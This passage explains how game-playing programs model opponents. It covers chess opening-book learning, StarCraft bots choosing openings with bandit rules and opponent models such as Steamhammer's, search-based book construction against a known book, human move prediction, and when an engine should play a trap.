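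A further experiment by Flick and colleagues came closer to book learning. Stockfish 19 first played 6,960 games to find which of four replies scored best for Black against each of three first moves, at two levels of White's strength. The researchers then fixed those replies and compared them with a standard book and with the engine's free choice in 5,220 new games. The learned replies scored 3.3 points less than free choice against the weaker White and 3.9 points less against the stronger one. Neither difference was statistically reliable, so learning may have done no harm, but there was no sign that it helped.

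Longer opening lines offered somewhat more to learn. In a comparison of 18 of them, two pairs from the same opening family differed by more than 13 points even after a correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers warned that these gaps were probably overestimates because they were the largest of 42. None of the experiments paired Stockfish with an opponent that had its own characteristic mistakes. A line that such an opponent plays badly may have a much larger effect, as in MChess's 19–0 win against Hiarcs 3, so a program could find it in far fewer games.

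## How does a program find one opponent's weak opening by trial and error?

A chess engine rarely plays one rival often enough to tell a good opening from a mediocre one. This is easier for StarCraft programs, called bots, which meet each rival 90 to 200 times in the larger tournaments and may keep files on it. The success rates of their openings can also differ by 60 percentage points.

In StarCraft: Brood War, two players each control one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg). They gather minerals and gas and spend them on buildings and soldiers, and each tries to destroy everything the other has built. Both play at the same time and see only the parts of the map near their own units, so each usually commits to an opening before knowing what the other is doing.

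Choosing an opening is a little like playing rock-paper-scissors. A player can attack early with cheap soldiers (a rush), take a second base early to earn more (an expansion), or build defenses first. According to the organizers' slides, *AIIDE 2019 Starcraft AI Competition*, rushing beats expanding, expanding beats defending, and defending beats rushing. So if a bot always opens the same way, its opponents can find an opening that beats it.

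### What a bot may remember

The AIIDE conference on artificial intelligence in games has held a StarCraft tournament since 2010. Churchill (2016) writes in *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)* that programs began storing files in 2012. He organizes the tournament and also enters it with UAlbertaBot.

The AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition's *Tournament Rules* give each bot a read folder and a write folder on a central server. Before a game, the server copies the read folder to the machine where the bot will play. During the game, the bot can read that copy and write new files, which go to its write folder on the server afterward. A round ends when every bot has played every other on the current map. The server then copies each write folder into the matching read folder and empties the write folder.

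A bot learns only from completed rounds, so no bot gains an advantage from a lucky schedule. The read folder starts empty and the server never clears it, but a new file replaces an old one with the same name. To keep a full history, a bot has to save updated running totals after each game or give every file a unique name.

In a 2015 exhibition match, the bot tscmoo, which had just won the tournament, lost to an expert human player. Churchill forgot to copy the bot's files before the next game, so tscmoo repeated the plan that had failed.

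### UCB1 and the cost of exploring

Choosing an opening from past results is a bandit problem, and UCB1 is a standard rule for such problems. It tries every option once, then computes an index for each before every game and plays the one with the highest:

index = mean + √(2 ln n / n_i).

Here the mean is the share of games won with that opening, n is the number of games played so far, and n_i is the number played with that opening. The square root accounts for uncertainty about the opening's true win rate. It shrinks as the bot plays the opening more and slowly grows while the bot plays others. Its size is set so that, for a given number of games, the chance that an opening's true win rate is above its index is at most 1/n⁴. The index is therefore a very generous estimate of how good the opening could still be, and it can even exceed 1.

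We can try this on real games played by AIUR, a Protoss bot with six openings. *AIUR learning results from AIIDE 2015* lists its 90 games against tscmoo. The last column adds the UCB1 index.

| Opening | Plan | Games | Won | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | Attack with dark templar, which are invisible | 3 | 0% | 1.73 |
| Cheese | Build cannons in the enemy's base | 5 | 0% | 1.34 |
| Fast expo | Build a second base first | 5 | 0% | 1.34 |
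| Macro | Prepare a strong army for the middle game | 6 | 0% | 1.22 |
| Defensive | Stay safe against rushes | 16 | 25% | 1.00 |
| Aggressive | Fly four soldiers into the enemy's base | 55 | 38% | 0.79 |

UCB1 would rank the most successful opening last. It would play rush next and, if rush lost twice more, try cheese and fast expo, which had lost all five of their games. A few losses are weak evidence that an opening is bad. An opening that wins half its games will lose the first three one time in eight, and the first five one time in 32. But after 55 games with the aggressive opening, its true win rate is unlikely to be much above 50%.

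This caution leads to more losses in a short series. If the win rates in the table were the true ones, a bot following UCB1 from the start would have played the aggressive opening about 29 times, the defensive one 19 times, and each of the four hopeless ones about ten times. It would have won about 16 games, while AIUR won 25. UCB1 wastes a smaller share of its games as the series gets longer, but 90 games is too few for that to help much.

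### What AIUR did instead

*What AIUR learned* describes a simpler rule. AIUR tried each opening about once, then played whichever had the best record, except in 6% of games, when it picked one at random. This is called an epsilon-greedy rule, where epsilon is the share of random choices.

AIUR also kept separate records for maps with two, three and four starting positions, so it never used the combined totals in the table. On four-position maps, it lost once each with the cheese, rush, fast expo and defensive openings, and twice with macro. It played the aggressive opening in the other 39 games and won 41% of them. On three-position maps, it lost all 18 games, so no opening had a better record than the rest and AIUR kept switching among them.

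With six openings and a random choice in 6% of games, a discarded opening had about a 1% chance of being played in any one game. On four-position maps, 39 games remained after the initial tries, so the opening had about a one in three chance of being played again. On three-position maps, 12 games remained, and the chance was about one in nine. An opening that would win 60% of its games in the long run could lose its first game and never be played again in the tournament.

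Something like this may have happened against the bot LetaBot. AIUR's rush won all 17 games on two-position maps and 37 of 38 on four-position maps. On three-position maps, AIUR tried the rush once, lost, and never used it again. AIUR won only six of its 18 games on those maps. One loss isn't enough to tell whether the rush was bad there or just unlucky, but its 54 wins in 55 games on the other maps made it well worth another try.

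A single record for all maps would have avoided this mistake but caused others. Against the bot Xelnaga, for example, cheese won all 19 games on two-position maps but only one of four on other maps. As with chess books that keep a record for each opponent, dividing the records more finely lets a program find more specific weaknesses but leaves it with less evidence for each.

### How much the learning was worth

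In the 2015 AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition, AIUR had won 63% of its games after 20 rounds and 73% after 90, according to the competition's report. The second figure matches its final score, so the percentages are cumulative, and AIUR must have won about 76% of its games in rounds 21 to 90. Differences between maps can't explain the improvement, because both figures cover complete passes through the ten maps. Some rivals were learning too, which should have made it harder for AIUR to improve.

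Results were similar in other years. In 2013, the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition reported that Skynet gained about ten percentage points over 30 to 40 rounds by learning which strategy to choose, and that AIUR climbed from sixth place to third.

The openings that AIUR settled on differed from opponent to opponent:

| Opponent | Most-played opening | Won with it | Won with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
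| ZZZKBot | Defensive | 41% of 73 | 0% of 17 |
| tscmoo | Aggressive | 38% of 55 | 11% of 35 |
| NUSBot | Defensive | 77% of 64 | 27% of 26 |
| LetaBot | Rush | 96% of 56 | 32% of 34 |
| IceBot | Fast expo | 98% of 58 | 50% of 32 |

The table somewhat overstates how well AIUR's favorite openings worked, because AIUR kept playing whichever ones happened to win early. But luck is unlikely to explain gaps this wide, and in one case the cause is clear. ZZZKBot attacked with its first few soldiers in every game, and AIUR beat it only with the opening designed to survive a rush.

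Such gaps are also why trial and error works better here than in the chess experiments with Stockfish. By the same sample-size formula, separating 50% from 40% takes 385 games per opening, but separating 96% from 32% takes only about five. The formula is rough for such small samples, but the difference is still very large.

Learning which opening to use against each opponent doesn't help if one opening is best against all of them. UAlbertaBot used this kind of learning in 2012, but its developers found that it had a single dominant strategy, so it was less likely to win the games in which it tried anything else.

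### Too little exploration, and too much

Jay Scott's bot Steamhammer usually plays Zerg and knows about 100 openings, which makes the problem harder. A 2018 tournament at the Computational Intelligence in Games conference had 125 rounds, and Steamhammer kept records of its last 100 completed games against each opponent. Those records include a success, a hopeless case and a missed opportunity.

The success came against McRave. Steamhammer lost all five recorded games in which it tried four other openings, but won all five games it opened with an early attack by fast zerglings, the cheapest Zerg soldiers. Five wins are decent evidence of a good opening, since one that won 55% of the time would win five in a row only about one time in 20.

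Steamhammer tried 22 openings against PurpleWave in 58 recorded games and lost every game. A bandit rule can only find which of a bot's existing openings works best, given how well the bot plays them. In 2019, a later version of Steamhammer won 44% of 50 games against PurpleWave with an opening that wasn't among those 22.

Steamhammer missed an opportunity against Iron, a Terran bot that does not learn. It played one opening in 83 of 100 games and won 12% of those 83. Another opening was designed for opponents that build a factory early, as Iron does, but Steamhammer played it only once and lost. Scott considered this its best opening against Iron, concluded that Steamhammer had not explored enough, and changed the next version to explore more. In 2019, Steamhammer won 64% of 39 games against Iron with that opening and 84% of 43 games with a different one, though it had also improved in other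 ways.

Steamhammer had the opposite problem against BananaBrain in 2022, when it tried 65 openings in 200 games. The best opening won 12 of 47 games, or 26%, and the other 64 won 12 of 153, or 8%. If Steamhammer had played only its best opening and kept winning 26% of the time, it would have won about 52 games instead of 24. But it had to play some games to find out which opening was best, and BananaBrain might have adapted if it had faced only one.

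Steamhammer's games against UAlbertaBot show more clearly how exploration wastes games once a strong opening is known. In 2019, Steamhammer won 97% of 71 games with a very defensive opening. It also played 28 games with an alternative that won 75%, about six fewer wins than it would have had at the 97% rate. For 2022, Scott set Steamhammer to play the defensive opening every time, and it won 96% of 200 games.

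Exploration can also find a winning opening too late. Against the bot Microwave in 2022, Steamhammer first tried a certain zergling opening when eight games remained, and won all eight.

### Did bots learn to crash their opponent?

Steamhammer crashed in nearly half of its games in the 2018 tournament, and a crash counts as a win for the opponent. Scott noticed that the number of crashes depended strongly on the opponent, and he inferred that many opponents had learned to cause them.

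A bot could learn to exploit a bug in its opponent without anyone having planned it. Suppose one of the bot's openings happens to trigger a bug in Steamhammer. The bot records a win, the opening's record improves, and the bot plays it more often. The AIIDE rules ban bots that crash StarCraft intentionally, but a bot that stores only wins and losses can't distinguish a win caused by a bug from any other.

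Scott inferred this from crash rates, and the evidence is mixed. Steamhammer couldn't save a game's record after a crash, so missing records indicate crashes. Out of a possible 100 games per opponent, it had an average of 46 on record against the ten highest-placed opponents and 74 against the ten lowest-placed. Scott expected stronger bots to be learners more often, so this difference fits his inference. The full record against Iron, the strong bot that does not learn, fits it too.

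PurpleWave is a weaker example of a bot learning to cause crashes. Only 58 games against it survived, so Steamhammer probably crashed in more than half of the 125 rounds. But PurpleWave won every completed game, so by Scott's own reasoning it had nothing to gain from learning to cause a crash. A bot that plays the same plan every time could also trigger a bug repeatedly without learning anything. Crash rates that rose from round to round would be better evidence of learning.

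Steamhammer also benefited from bugs in its opponents. The version of Locutus that won the 2018 tournament malfunctioned when zerglings arrived at certain times, and Steamhammer won five of nine recorded games with an opening that produced them.

Steamhammer's 2022 games against Stardust show a clearer case of misplaced credit. Steamhammer won five of 16 games with one zergling opening, and at least three of those wins came within about a second of the start. Scott attributed such wins to Stardust crashing. The opening could not have caused them because it had not yet begun, but Steamhammer credited it and kept using it. It never retried most of the openings that lost their first game.

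### Learning from more than the result

A program can learn very little about what the opponent did from a win or a loss alone. Steamhammer therefore also tries to recognize the opponent's plan, according to *the opponent model in Steamhammer 1.4*. It distinguishes seven plans, including a fast rush, a heavier rush, an expansion with or without defenses, and a "turtle" that builds defenses without expanding. If it recognizes none of them, it records the plan as unknown.

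After each game, Steamhammer saves the opening it played, the plan it predicted for the opponent, the plan it recognized, the result, and the times of events such as the opponent's first attack unit. Before the next game, it counts how often this opponent has played each plan, giving recent games more weight and ignoring unknown plans.

Suppose an opponent rushed in six games and then expanded in the next three, and each game counts 80% as much as the one after it (the figures are invented). The three expansions have weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64, which add up to 2.44. The weights of the six older rushes add up to 1.89. Steamhammer would now predict an expansion, although the opponent has rushed twice as often.

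Scott can list openings to use against each plan, so the bot doesn't have to discover them by losing games. This is faster than a bandit rule because every game gives information about the opponent, whichever opening Steamhammer played. A bandit rule needs 100 games to try each of 100 openings once, while a bot with prepared answers to seven plans may need only a few games to identify the one it faces.

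Steamhammer can also change its prediction during a game. UAlbertaBot plays a randomly assigned race, and Steamhammer at first predicts a heavy rush. If scouting shows that UAlbertaBot is Zerg, Steamhammer considers only UAlbertaBot's earlier games as Zerg, predicts a fast rush instead and starts defending at once.

How well prediction works depends on how much the opponent varies its openings. In 2019, Steamhammer's prediction matched the plan it later recognized in 91% of games against Iron and about 90% against PurpleWave, but only about 27% against BananaBrain, which varied its openings. These figures rely on Steamhammer's own recognition of plans, which Scott called crude and often badly wrong, though useful on balance. Accurate predictions also didn't guarantee wins. Steamhammer won 67% of those games against Iron and 28% against PurpleWave. Scott found it much harder to program good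 reactions than to program the predictions.

### Starting with a hint

A bot can also start a tournament with some evidence already in its files. AIUR's developers added a feature to train it against a chosen opponent beforehand. In 2021, Scott used a simpler method, described in Steamhammer's *Release 3.5.10*. For each of nine likely opponents, he picked a few openings that had won before or looked promising, and added one made-up win for each to Steamhammer's records.

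One invented win is enough to get an opening tried, and a few real losses outweigh it. If the program uses a plain average, the opening's record falls to 50% after one loss, 33% after two and 25% after three, so the third loss would put it below an alternative with a 30% record. If the opponent had changed, a long history of real games would take much longer to outweigh.

The overall effect of the hints in 2021 is hard to see. Steamhammer won 49.8% of its games in that year's AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition and placed fourth of ten, after winning 54% and placing seventh of 13 the year before. The opponents were different, so neither the change in win rate nor the change in rank isolates the effect of the hints.

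The records from 2022 are more informative. Scott gave Steamhammer hints for Microwave, four openings that had worked on BASIL, a ladder where bots play continuously. One of them won 91% of 79 games. A hint for McRave turned out badly, but Steamhammer played that opening only seven times. Another hint for McRave won 67% of 78 games. Good hints like these saved Steamhammer a lot of searching. Against PurpleWave, the hinted opening won 35% of 34 games. About a third of the way through its record against that bot, Steamhammer found a better opening by itself, which won 69% of 52 games.

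### Beating everyone and finishing fourth

A bot that one rival can exploit may still do well against the rest, and this can produce cycles. Churchill describes one among the top three bots of 2011. Skynet beat UAlbertaBot in 26 of 30 games, UAlbertaBot beat AIUR in 29 of 30, and AIUR beat Skynet in 19 of 30. The last result is the least certain, because AIUR would win at least 19 of 30 games against an equal opponent about one time in ten. Bots couldn't store files that year, so if the cycle was real, it came from how they were built.

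The organizers found a much longer cycle in 2017. Their slides, *AIIDE 2017 Starcraft AI Competition*, identify the top ten bots by their final places:

1 > 2 > 10 > 6 > 3 > 5 > 8 > 9 > 4 > 7 > 1.

Each bot beat the next one in the chain, so the seventh-placed bot beat the winner and the tenth-placed bot, Steamhammer, beat the sixth.

A single upset, in which a lower-ranked bot beats a higher-ranked one, can create a long cycle. If each of ten bots beats all those ranked below it, except that the tenth beats the first, the cycle runs through all ten. The 2017 chain contains four upsets (10 over 6, 6 over 3, 9 over 4 and 7 over 1), and the other six results matched the standings. In 2019, with 13 entrants instead of 28, the organizers reported no real cycle.

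UAlbertaBot's result in 2015 shows a different way for head-to-head results and standings to disagree. It was the only bot to win more than half its games against every other, yet it came fourth:

| Bot | Wins | Share of games |
|---|---|---|
| tscmoo | 1,673 | 88.5% |
| ZZZKBot | 1,660 | 87.8% |
| Overkill | 1,525 | 80.7% |
| UAlbertaBot | 1,515 | 80.2% |

UAlbertaBot beat all three bots that finished above it, so there is no cycle at the top. The tournament ranks bots by total wins, and out of 90 games against each opponent, tscmoo won on average seven or eight more than UAlbertaBot did. Those extra wins against the rest of the field outweighed tscmoo's loss to UAlbertaBot in their direct match.

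Overkill used learning that year and UAlbertaBot did not. The organizers credited learning with the few percentage points that took Overkill past UAlbertaBot in the second half of the tournament. The final gap was ten wins in 1,890 games. A bot that learns to score more against many opponents can therefore rank above a bot that beats it head to head.

The same thing happened in 2023. *AIIDE 2023* shows that Stardust had a winning record against each of its eight rivals. BananaBrain still overtook it late in the tournament because it beat most of the other programs by wider margins than Stardust did.

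Steamhammer's placings suggest that using good records to choose the right opening helps a bot, but it still has to play the rest of the game. Since 2018 it has finished between fourth and eighth in every AIIDE tournament, winning 49% to 61% of its games, according to *tournament history*. In 2024 it came sixth of ten with 51%. In 2025 it played a random race, as UAlbertaBot had, and came sixth of 11 with 49%. Stardust won 95.6% of its games in 2021. The next year, even after trying 58 openings against Stardust, Steamhammer won only 18% of their games, and some of those wins came from crashes.

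AIIDE's call for the 2026 competition again lists opponent modeling among the techniques the competition is meant to exhibit. Scott entered a new version of his bot in October. He writes on the bot's page, *Steamhammer*, that it plays better than the previous release but has a lower ladder rating when it plays a random race, because its opponents have improved rapidly in recent months. He expects that AI coding is the reason for their improvement. If rivals now change that quickly, last year's records will go out of date sooner, and a bot will have to do more of its learning during the tournament.

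## How can openings be prepared against an opponent whose habits are known?

A bot that finds a rival's weak opening by trial and error loses games in the process. Someone who has the rival's opening book, or a file of its past games, can do much of this work before the first game. They can use the record to identify the positions that are likely to arise and analyze only those.

### Building one book against another

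*Search-Based Opening Book Construction* (2017), by the computer scientist John Fishburn, describes a chess program that takes an opponent's opening book and builds a new book to play against it, with separate versions for White and Black.

The program stores positions as a graph, in which each move is an arrow from one position to the next. If two move orders lead to the same position, the program stores that position once, with two arrows leading into it. Each position has a reach probability, the chance that a game between the two books will get there. To build a book for White, the program works as follows:

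1. It begins with the starting position, which has a reach probability of 1.
2. It picks the position with the highest reach probability among those for which it has not yet worked out the next move.
3. If Black is to move, it copies Black's moves and their probabilities from the opponent's book. Each new position gets the old reach probability multiplied by the probability of the move.
4. If White is to move, it searches for the best move and adds only that one. White will always play it, so the reach probability stays the same.
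5. It returns to step 2.

The depth of each search also depends on the reach probability.

Suppose the search picks 1.e4 for White, and Black's book answers with 1...c5 half the time, 1...e5 30% of the time and 1...e6 20% of the time (all the figures in this example are invented). The position after 1...c5 is the likeliest, so the program searches there first and finds, say, 2.Nf3. Black's book replies 2...d6 (50%), 2...Nc6 (30%) or 2...e6 (20%). The likeliest of these positions has a reach probability of only 0.25, so the program turns next to 1...e5, at 0.30. It finds 2.Nf3 again, and Black's book replies 2...Nc6 (90%) or 2...Nf6 (10%). Six positions now need a White move:

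| Position | Calculation | Reach probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 | 0.30 × 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 1.e4 c5 2.Nf3 d6 | 0.50 × 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1.e4 e6 | 1 × 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.e4 c5 2.Nf3 Nc6 | 0.50 × 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 1.e4 c5 2.Nf3 e6 | 0.50 × 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nf6 | 0.30 × 0.10 | 0.03 |

The program will therefore choose White's third move in two lines before it considers White's second move against 1...e6. Suppose it picks 2.Nf3 there too, and Black's book answers 2...c5 half the time. This leads to the same position as 1.e4 c5 2.Nf3 e6, whose reach probability rises from 0.10 to 0.20. The program will now consider that position before the one at 0.15.

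A sequence of moves that returned to an earlier position would create a loop in the graph. To prevent this, the program traces every path back to the start and leaves out any move that would close a loop. Fishburn, who posted as jack512 on a computer-chess forum, said this happened only a handful of times in his largest book, in positions that had a few-in-a-million chance of being reached.

The method works best against an opponent with narrow habits. If Black's book chose equally among three replies at every move, the chance of reaching any one line after six replies would be 1 in 729. If Black played the main reply 90% of the time, the main line would arise in 53% of games, and the program could prepare it in much more depth.

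However, the opponent's habits affect only which positions the program analyzes, not which move it chooses there, because the search still assumes the strongest reply. Suppose move A leaves White 0.3 pawns ahead against the best reply. Move B leaves the game level against the best reply, but 70% of the time the move from Black's book is a mistake that puts White 1.5 pawns ahead. B is worth 1.05 pawns on average, and A is worth 0.3 if Black's book has the correct reply, yet Fishburn's program would play A. It can punish a mistake in Black's book if ordinary good moves happen to lead there, but it doesn't steer toward one, as a killer line does.

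### A better book, or a book fitted to its opponent?

Fishburn used Crafty for the searches and the Black book that came with Crafty 25.0.1 as the opponent. He built a series of White books with increasing amounts of computing time. The strongest took as much computing as one processor does in 12 days. In 1,000-game matches against Crafty's Black book, White performed 64 Elo points better with this book than with Crafty's own White book.

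In the first version of his paper, Fishburn reported that the new book scored 62.7%. That equals a lead of about 90 Elo points, but part of the lead comes from moving first. The two figures imply that Crafty's own White book scored about 54%, so the new book added nearly nine percentage points. The margin of error for the difference between two such matches is at most four or five percentage points, unless many games were repeats. The improvement is probably real, but it may have little to do with exploiting the opponent.

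Jon Dart, who develops the engine Arasan, called the result unsurprising in the forum thread on the revised paper, because the new book was larger, so White could follow it for longer, and it contained searches that Crafty would otherwise have done during the game. Dart also thought that using the same engine on both sides helped White stay in its book, since an engine that evaluated positions differently would be more likely to leave the stored lines.

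In an earlier thread on the paper, Milos pointed out that a program still in its opening book uses almost no time, which leaves it more for the rest of the game. Corbit objected that opening books contain bad moves, which can outweigh the benefit of the extra time. Milos replied that this was true of books in general but not of this one, because Crafty had chosen the moves itself with deeper searches than it would have time for in a game.

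Milos had tested Brainfish, an engine with a much larger computer-built book, against the same engine without the book. When Brainfish left its book, he reset its opponent's clock to cancel out the time Brainfish had saved. The book then added less than 30 Elo points. He concluded that most of Fishburn's gain also came from extra thinking time, but he had not run this test on Fishburn's book. He also didn't report Brainfish's gain without the clock reset, so his result doesn't show how much of that gain came from saved time.

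H. G. Muller argued that stored searches could help against any opponent. Hyatt, posting as bob in *Search-based opening book*, had said that he tried several ways of improving a book by search and never found one that worked. Muller answered that a move from a search much longer than the game allows should be better than one the engine finds during play, and should also save time.

To separate this general benefit from exploitation, a tester could play the same White book against a different Black book. The gain would seem to depend on Crafty's Black book if it disappeared, whereas a White book that kept its 64 points would be good in general. But White would probably run out of stored moves sooner against the unfamiliar book and save less time, so the tester should also equalize the clocks, as Milos did. A more thorough test would add a second White book, built against the second Black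 book with the same computing time, and play both White books against both Black books. If knowing the opponent matters, each White book should do best against the Black book it was built for.

A book can also suit the engine that built it better than it suits others. Fishburn advised rebuilding the book whenever the engine changes. Frank Quisinsky, who compiles opening books, estimated that about 10% of the moves in a book tuned with one engine lead to positions too unbalanced for a group of other engines.

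Wu (2018) noted in an *Editorial* for the ICGA Journal that Fishburn's method can be tailored to any player whose opening moves have known probabilities. The player can be a person, though the probabilities then have to be estimated from past games, whereas a program's book may list them.

### Predicting a person's moves

Steven Walczak's *Pattern-Based Tactical Planning* (1992) used induction, or generalizing from examples, to find patterns in an opponent's behavior and plan against them, with chess as the test case. He later addressed openings in a 1996 conference paper listed on the Chessprogramming wiki, *Improving Opening Book Performance Through Modeling of Chess Opponents*.

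*Cognitive Game Theory*, a set of lecture slides by Novosad, Fox and Pouly, describes the Inductive Adversary Modeler, a program that searches an opponent's past games for "chunks", small groups of neighboring pieces of the same color. The program is based on the assumption that people remember positions as chunks, prefer familiar ones because they simplify a position, and return more often to those that have led to wins. To filter out accidental patterns, it keeps only chunks that appear in at least two games. In a sample of games by the world champion Mikhail Botvinnik, 28 of 272 patterns passed this test.

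During a game, the program looks for chunks that the opponent could complete in one move and predicts that move. It bases its initial confidence on how often the chunk has appeared, then adjusts it with rules of thumb. For example, it raises its confidence for larger chunks and for chunks from games the opponent won, and it drops the prediction if the opponent has just broken up the same chunk.

With 12 past games to learn from, three of the four predictions made with more than 50% confidence were correct. With 80 games, all three such predictions were correct. At the lowest confidence level, only about one prediction in six was correct in either case. There are too few confident predictions to be sure they are reliable, since a method that is right only 37% of the time would get three out of three about one time in 20. The program also used its predictions to concentrate its search on likelier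 moves, which let it search 12.5% deeper on average. Neither result shows how many more points an opening book would score with such a model.

Newer programs predict human moves with neural networks. The best known is Maia, which learned from human games at different levels of skill. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reports that an early method of adapting Maia to one player didn't help with 1,000 of that player's games and began to help at about 5,000. A newer system, Maia4All, improved its prediction accuracy by 1.9 percentage points with only 20 games.

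*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) explains how so few games can be enough. Maia4All first learns the styles of "prototype" players from about 2,500 games each. It then compares the new player with these prototypes to get a starting description, which it refines with the new player's own games. But the gain of 1.9 points is small, and most of what the system can predict about a player after 20 games comes from how other people play.

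The accuracy figure also leaves out how likely each move is. It counts how often the predicted move matches the real one, but people vary their moves, as *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* points out. Suppose a model always names each of two opponents' favorite replies. One opponent plays the favorite 95% of the time and is still in the main line after six moves in 74% of games. The other plays it 55% of the time and is still there in 3%. Preparing a single line deeply makes sense only against the first, and a model has to get the probabilities right to tell them apart.

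When a position is missing from someone's past games, a program can fall back on general habits. In *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players’ Moves in Chess*, Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025) predicted the opening moves of intermediate players from textbook principles such as controlling the center and castling early. They reported a 25% improvement in prediction compared with Maia.

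### How people prepare with software

One simple way to prepare is to practice against the opponent's own openings. Wüllenweber (2023), in *Mastering openings using Fritz 19*, describes how to do this with the chess program Fritz, which his company, ChessBase, sells. Someone who expects to play Black collects all the opponent's games as White, loads them into Fritz as an opening book and plays against the program. Fritz plays the opponent's moves as long as the game stays in the book, then continues in a balanced style.

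These practice games may not reproduce the opponent's habits exactly. Fritz bases the probability of each book move on how many moves follow it in the combined tree of games. An opponent might have played one move in ten nearly identical games and another in four very different ones. The four games could add more branches to the tree, so Fritz might play the rarer move more often. The ten games should count for more in Fishburn's calculation.

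Other tools compare both players. Hoang (2026), in *Opponent Prep (Updated)*, presents a free one that imports the games of two people from chess websites and sorts their openings into four groups:

| Group | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Strengths | Both people play the opening, and the user gets better results |
| Weaknesses | The user plays the opening, and the opponent does well in it |
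| Opportunities | The opponent plays the opening, but the user has more experience of it |
| Threats | The opponent is experienced and successful in the opening, and the user has little experience |

Hoang's tool therefore considers both whether the user can play an opening and whether the opponent plays it badly. The user can also step through the opponent's moves on a board and see where the opponent's openings overlap with their own.

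The newest commercial software lets people ask for this kind of information in words. ChessBase's *AI Powered Opening Preparation* (2026), published in November, gives the example of a top player who uses the database program ChessBase '27 to learn a particular opponent's strengths and weaknesses and decide which opening to play. ChessBase says the AI derives its information from millions of games within seconds. In a December announcement, ChessBase (2026) adds that users can also set a rating range and ask about particular positions or their own openings. This is a company's account of its own product and is not evidence that people who prepare this way score more points.

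The company's main database has also grown to 12.5 million games, almost 900,000 more than the year before, according to ChessBase's *Chess History in a database* (2026). But its usefulness for preparing against one person depends on how many of those games that person played.

### When preparation fails

Even a long record may contain only a few games that reach a given position. Suppose an opponent has 60 available games as White, 40 of which began with 1.e4. Black answered 1...c5 in 12 of those 40, and three of those 12 reached the position that the preparer wants to play. If the opponent chose the same move all three times, the true frequency of that move could still be as low as 37%, by the same calculation as for the chunk predictions. After ten identical choices out of ten, it could still be as low as 74%.

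Judging which openings an opponent plays badly is harder still. Suppose a player has a 50% chance of winning with each of eight openings and has played ten games with each, without draws. There is a 78% chance that at least one opening will show three wins or fewer, so software that looks for the worst record will often find a "weakness" that is only bad luck. Flick and colleagues recommend choosing an opening with one set of games and testing the choice with another. Someone preparing for a match could look for weak openings in the opponent's older games, then check whether the newer results were also poor.

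The opponent may also have changed openings since the recorded games, which makes every prepared line less likely to arise. If a line has a 25% chance of arising and preparation adds ten percentage points to the expected score when it does, the average gain is 2.5 percentage points per game. A 40% chance that the opponent has dropped the opening reduces this gain to 1.5 points.

Strong players tend to be more predictable at the start of the opening than later. *Quantifying human performance in chess* (2022) found that experts play their favorite opening much more often than their second favorite, while beginners play the two about equally often. But experts use a wider range of variations within their main openings, possibly to surprise opponents. Someone preparing for an expert may therefore guess the first few moves correctly and still not get the position they prepared.

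Some players deviate from their usual moves on purpose. *Dealing With Your Opponent's Preparation*, an article for amateur players, recommends small changes to a familiar opening, which it calls "jukes". A player learns a second good move in a familiar position and sometimes plays it instead of the usual one, so anything the opponent prepared beyond the usual move is wasted. Learning a juke takes less work than learning a whole new opening, which would also halve the practice a player gets with each. Jukes work best in sound openings, because a bad opening may offer only one playable move at a time.

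How much a player benefits from varying their openings depends on who will be preparing against them. The article contrasts an invitational tournament, where everyone knows the pairings well in advance, with fast online games against strangers, where variation has no benefit. It also advises serious tournament players to use anonymous online accounts so that opponents can't find their games. Anonymity may not fully protect them, because *Amadeus* (2026) cites research in which a program identified players from their moves alone.

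The player who prepares also takes a risk. Someone who memorizes a new line for 20 minutes before a game may reach a good position without knowing how to play it, against an opponent who has played that type of position for years. The article recommends looking the opponent up, then choosing among openings one already knows. Studying those openings also helps in later games, whereas a line learned for one opponent may never come up again.

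Professionals and their opponents both have more time to prepare. Chess masters who reviewed an AI player's games for *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) said that surprising people with a new best move is no longer feasible, because everyone has analyzed the best moves heavily. Professionals now look for slightly inferior moves that give the opponent difficult problems.

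## When should an engine play for a mistake it expects?

An engine that uses ordinary minimax search can't choose a slightly inferior move to give the opponent trouble. If a trap has a refutation, the engine assumes that the opponent will find it. Carmel and Markovitch explain in *Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search* (1996) that minimax makes this assumption because it has no information about how the opponent chooses moves.

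### How likely does the mistake have to be?

Suppose an engine can play a safe move that wins 60% of the time or a trap that wins 90% of the time if the opponent makes a mistake and 45% if not. (The figures are invented, and there are no draws.) If p is the chance of a mistake, the trap wins

0.90p + 0.45(1 − p) = 0.45 + 0.45p.

Suppose a safe move wins 60% of the time, and a trap wins 90% of the time if the opponent makes a mistake and 45% if they don't. The trap wins more often than the safe move when the chance of a mistake is more than one third. With a 50% chance of a mistake, it wins 67.5% of the time. In ordinary search, the trap's value is calculated for the opponent's best reply, so the engine compares 60% with 45% and plays the safe move however likely the mistake is.

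In general, the trap is the better choice when the chance of a mistake is more than

(safe − refuted) / (successful − refuted),

where each word stands for the engine's winning chances in that case. If the trap still wins 58% after the best reply, a 6% chance of a mistake is enough. If it wins only 20%, the chance has to be above 57%.

A wrong estimate can lead the engine to choose the worse move. If it puts the chance of a mistake at 50% and the real chance is 20%, the trap wins 54% of the time, six points less than the safe move. A trap that needs several mistakes is also less likely to work than each estimate suggests. If the opponent must go wrong three times in a row, with a 70% chance each time, the trap succeeds 34% of the time, which is barely enough to justify playing it in the first example.

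*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) defines a trap as a position in which a wrong move gives the other side a fairly simple way to win, and reports that such positions are common even in grandmaster games. But an engine can't infer from this how often players make the wrong move.

### Traps that cost nothing

If all of an engine's moves lead to the same result against best play, it can set a trap without giving anything up. Donkers gives an example in *Nosce Hostem* (2003), a doctoral thesis on search with opponent models. Two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of five, and whoever takes the last match wins. The first player can always win by starting with one, which leaves four. But suppose the second player knows that the first never takes three. The second player then takes one, leaving three. The first player takes one or two,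 and the second takes the rest and wins. An ordinary search would rate all three of the second player's moves as losses, so it would not favor this one.

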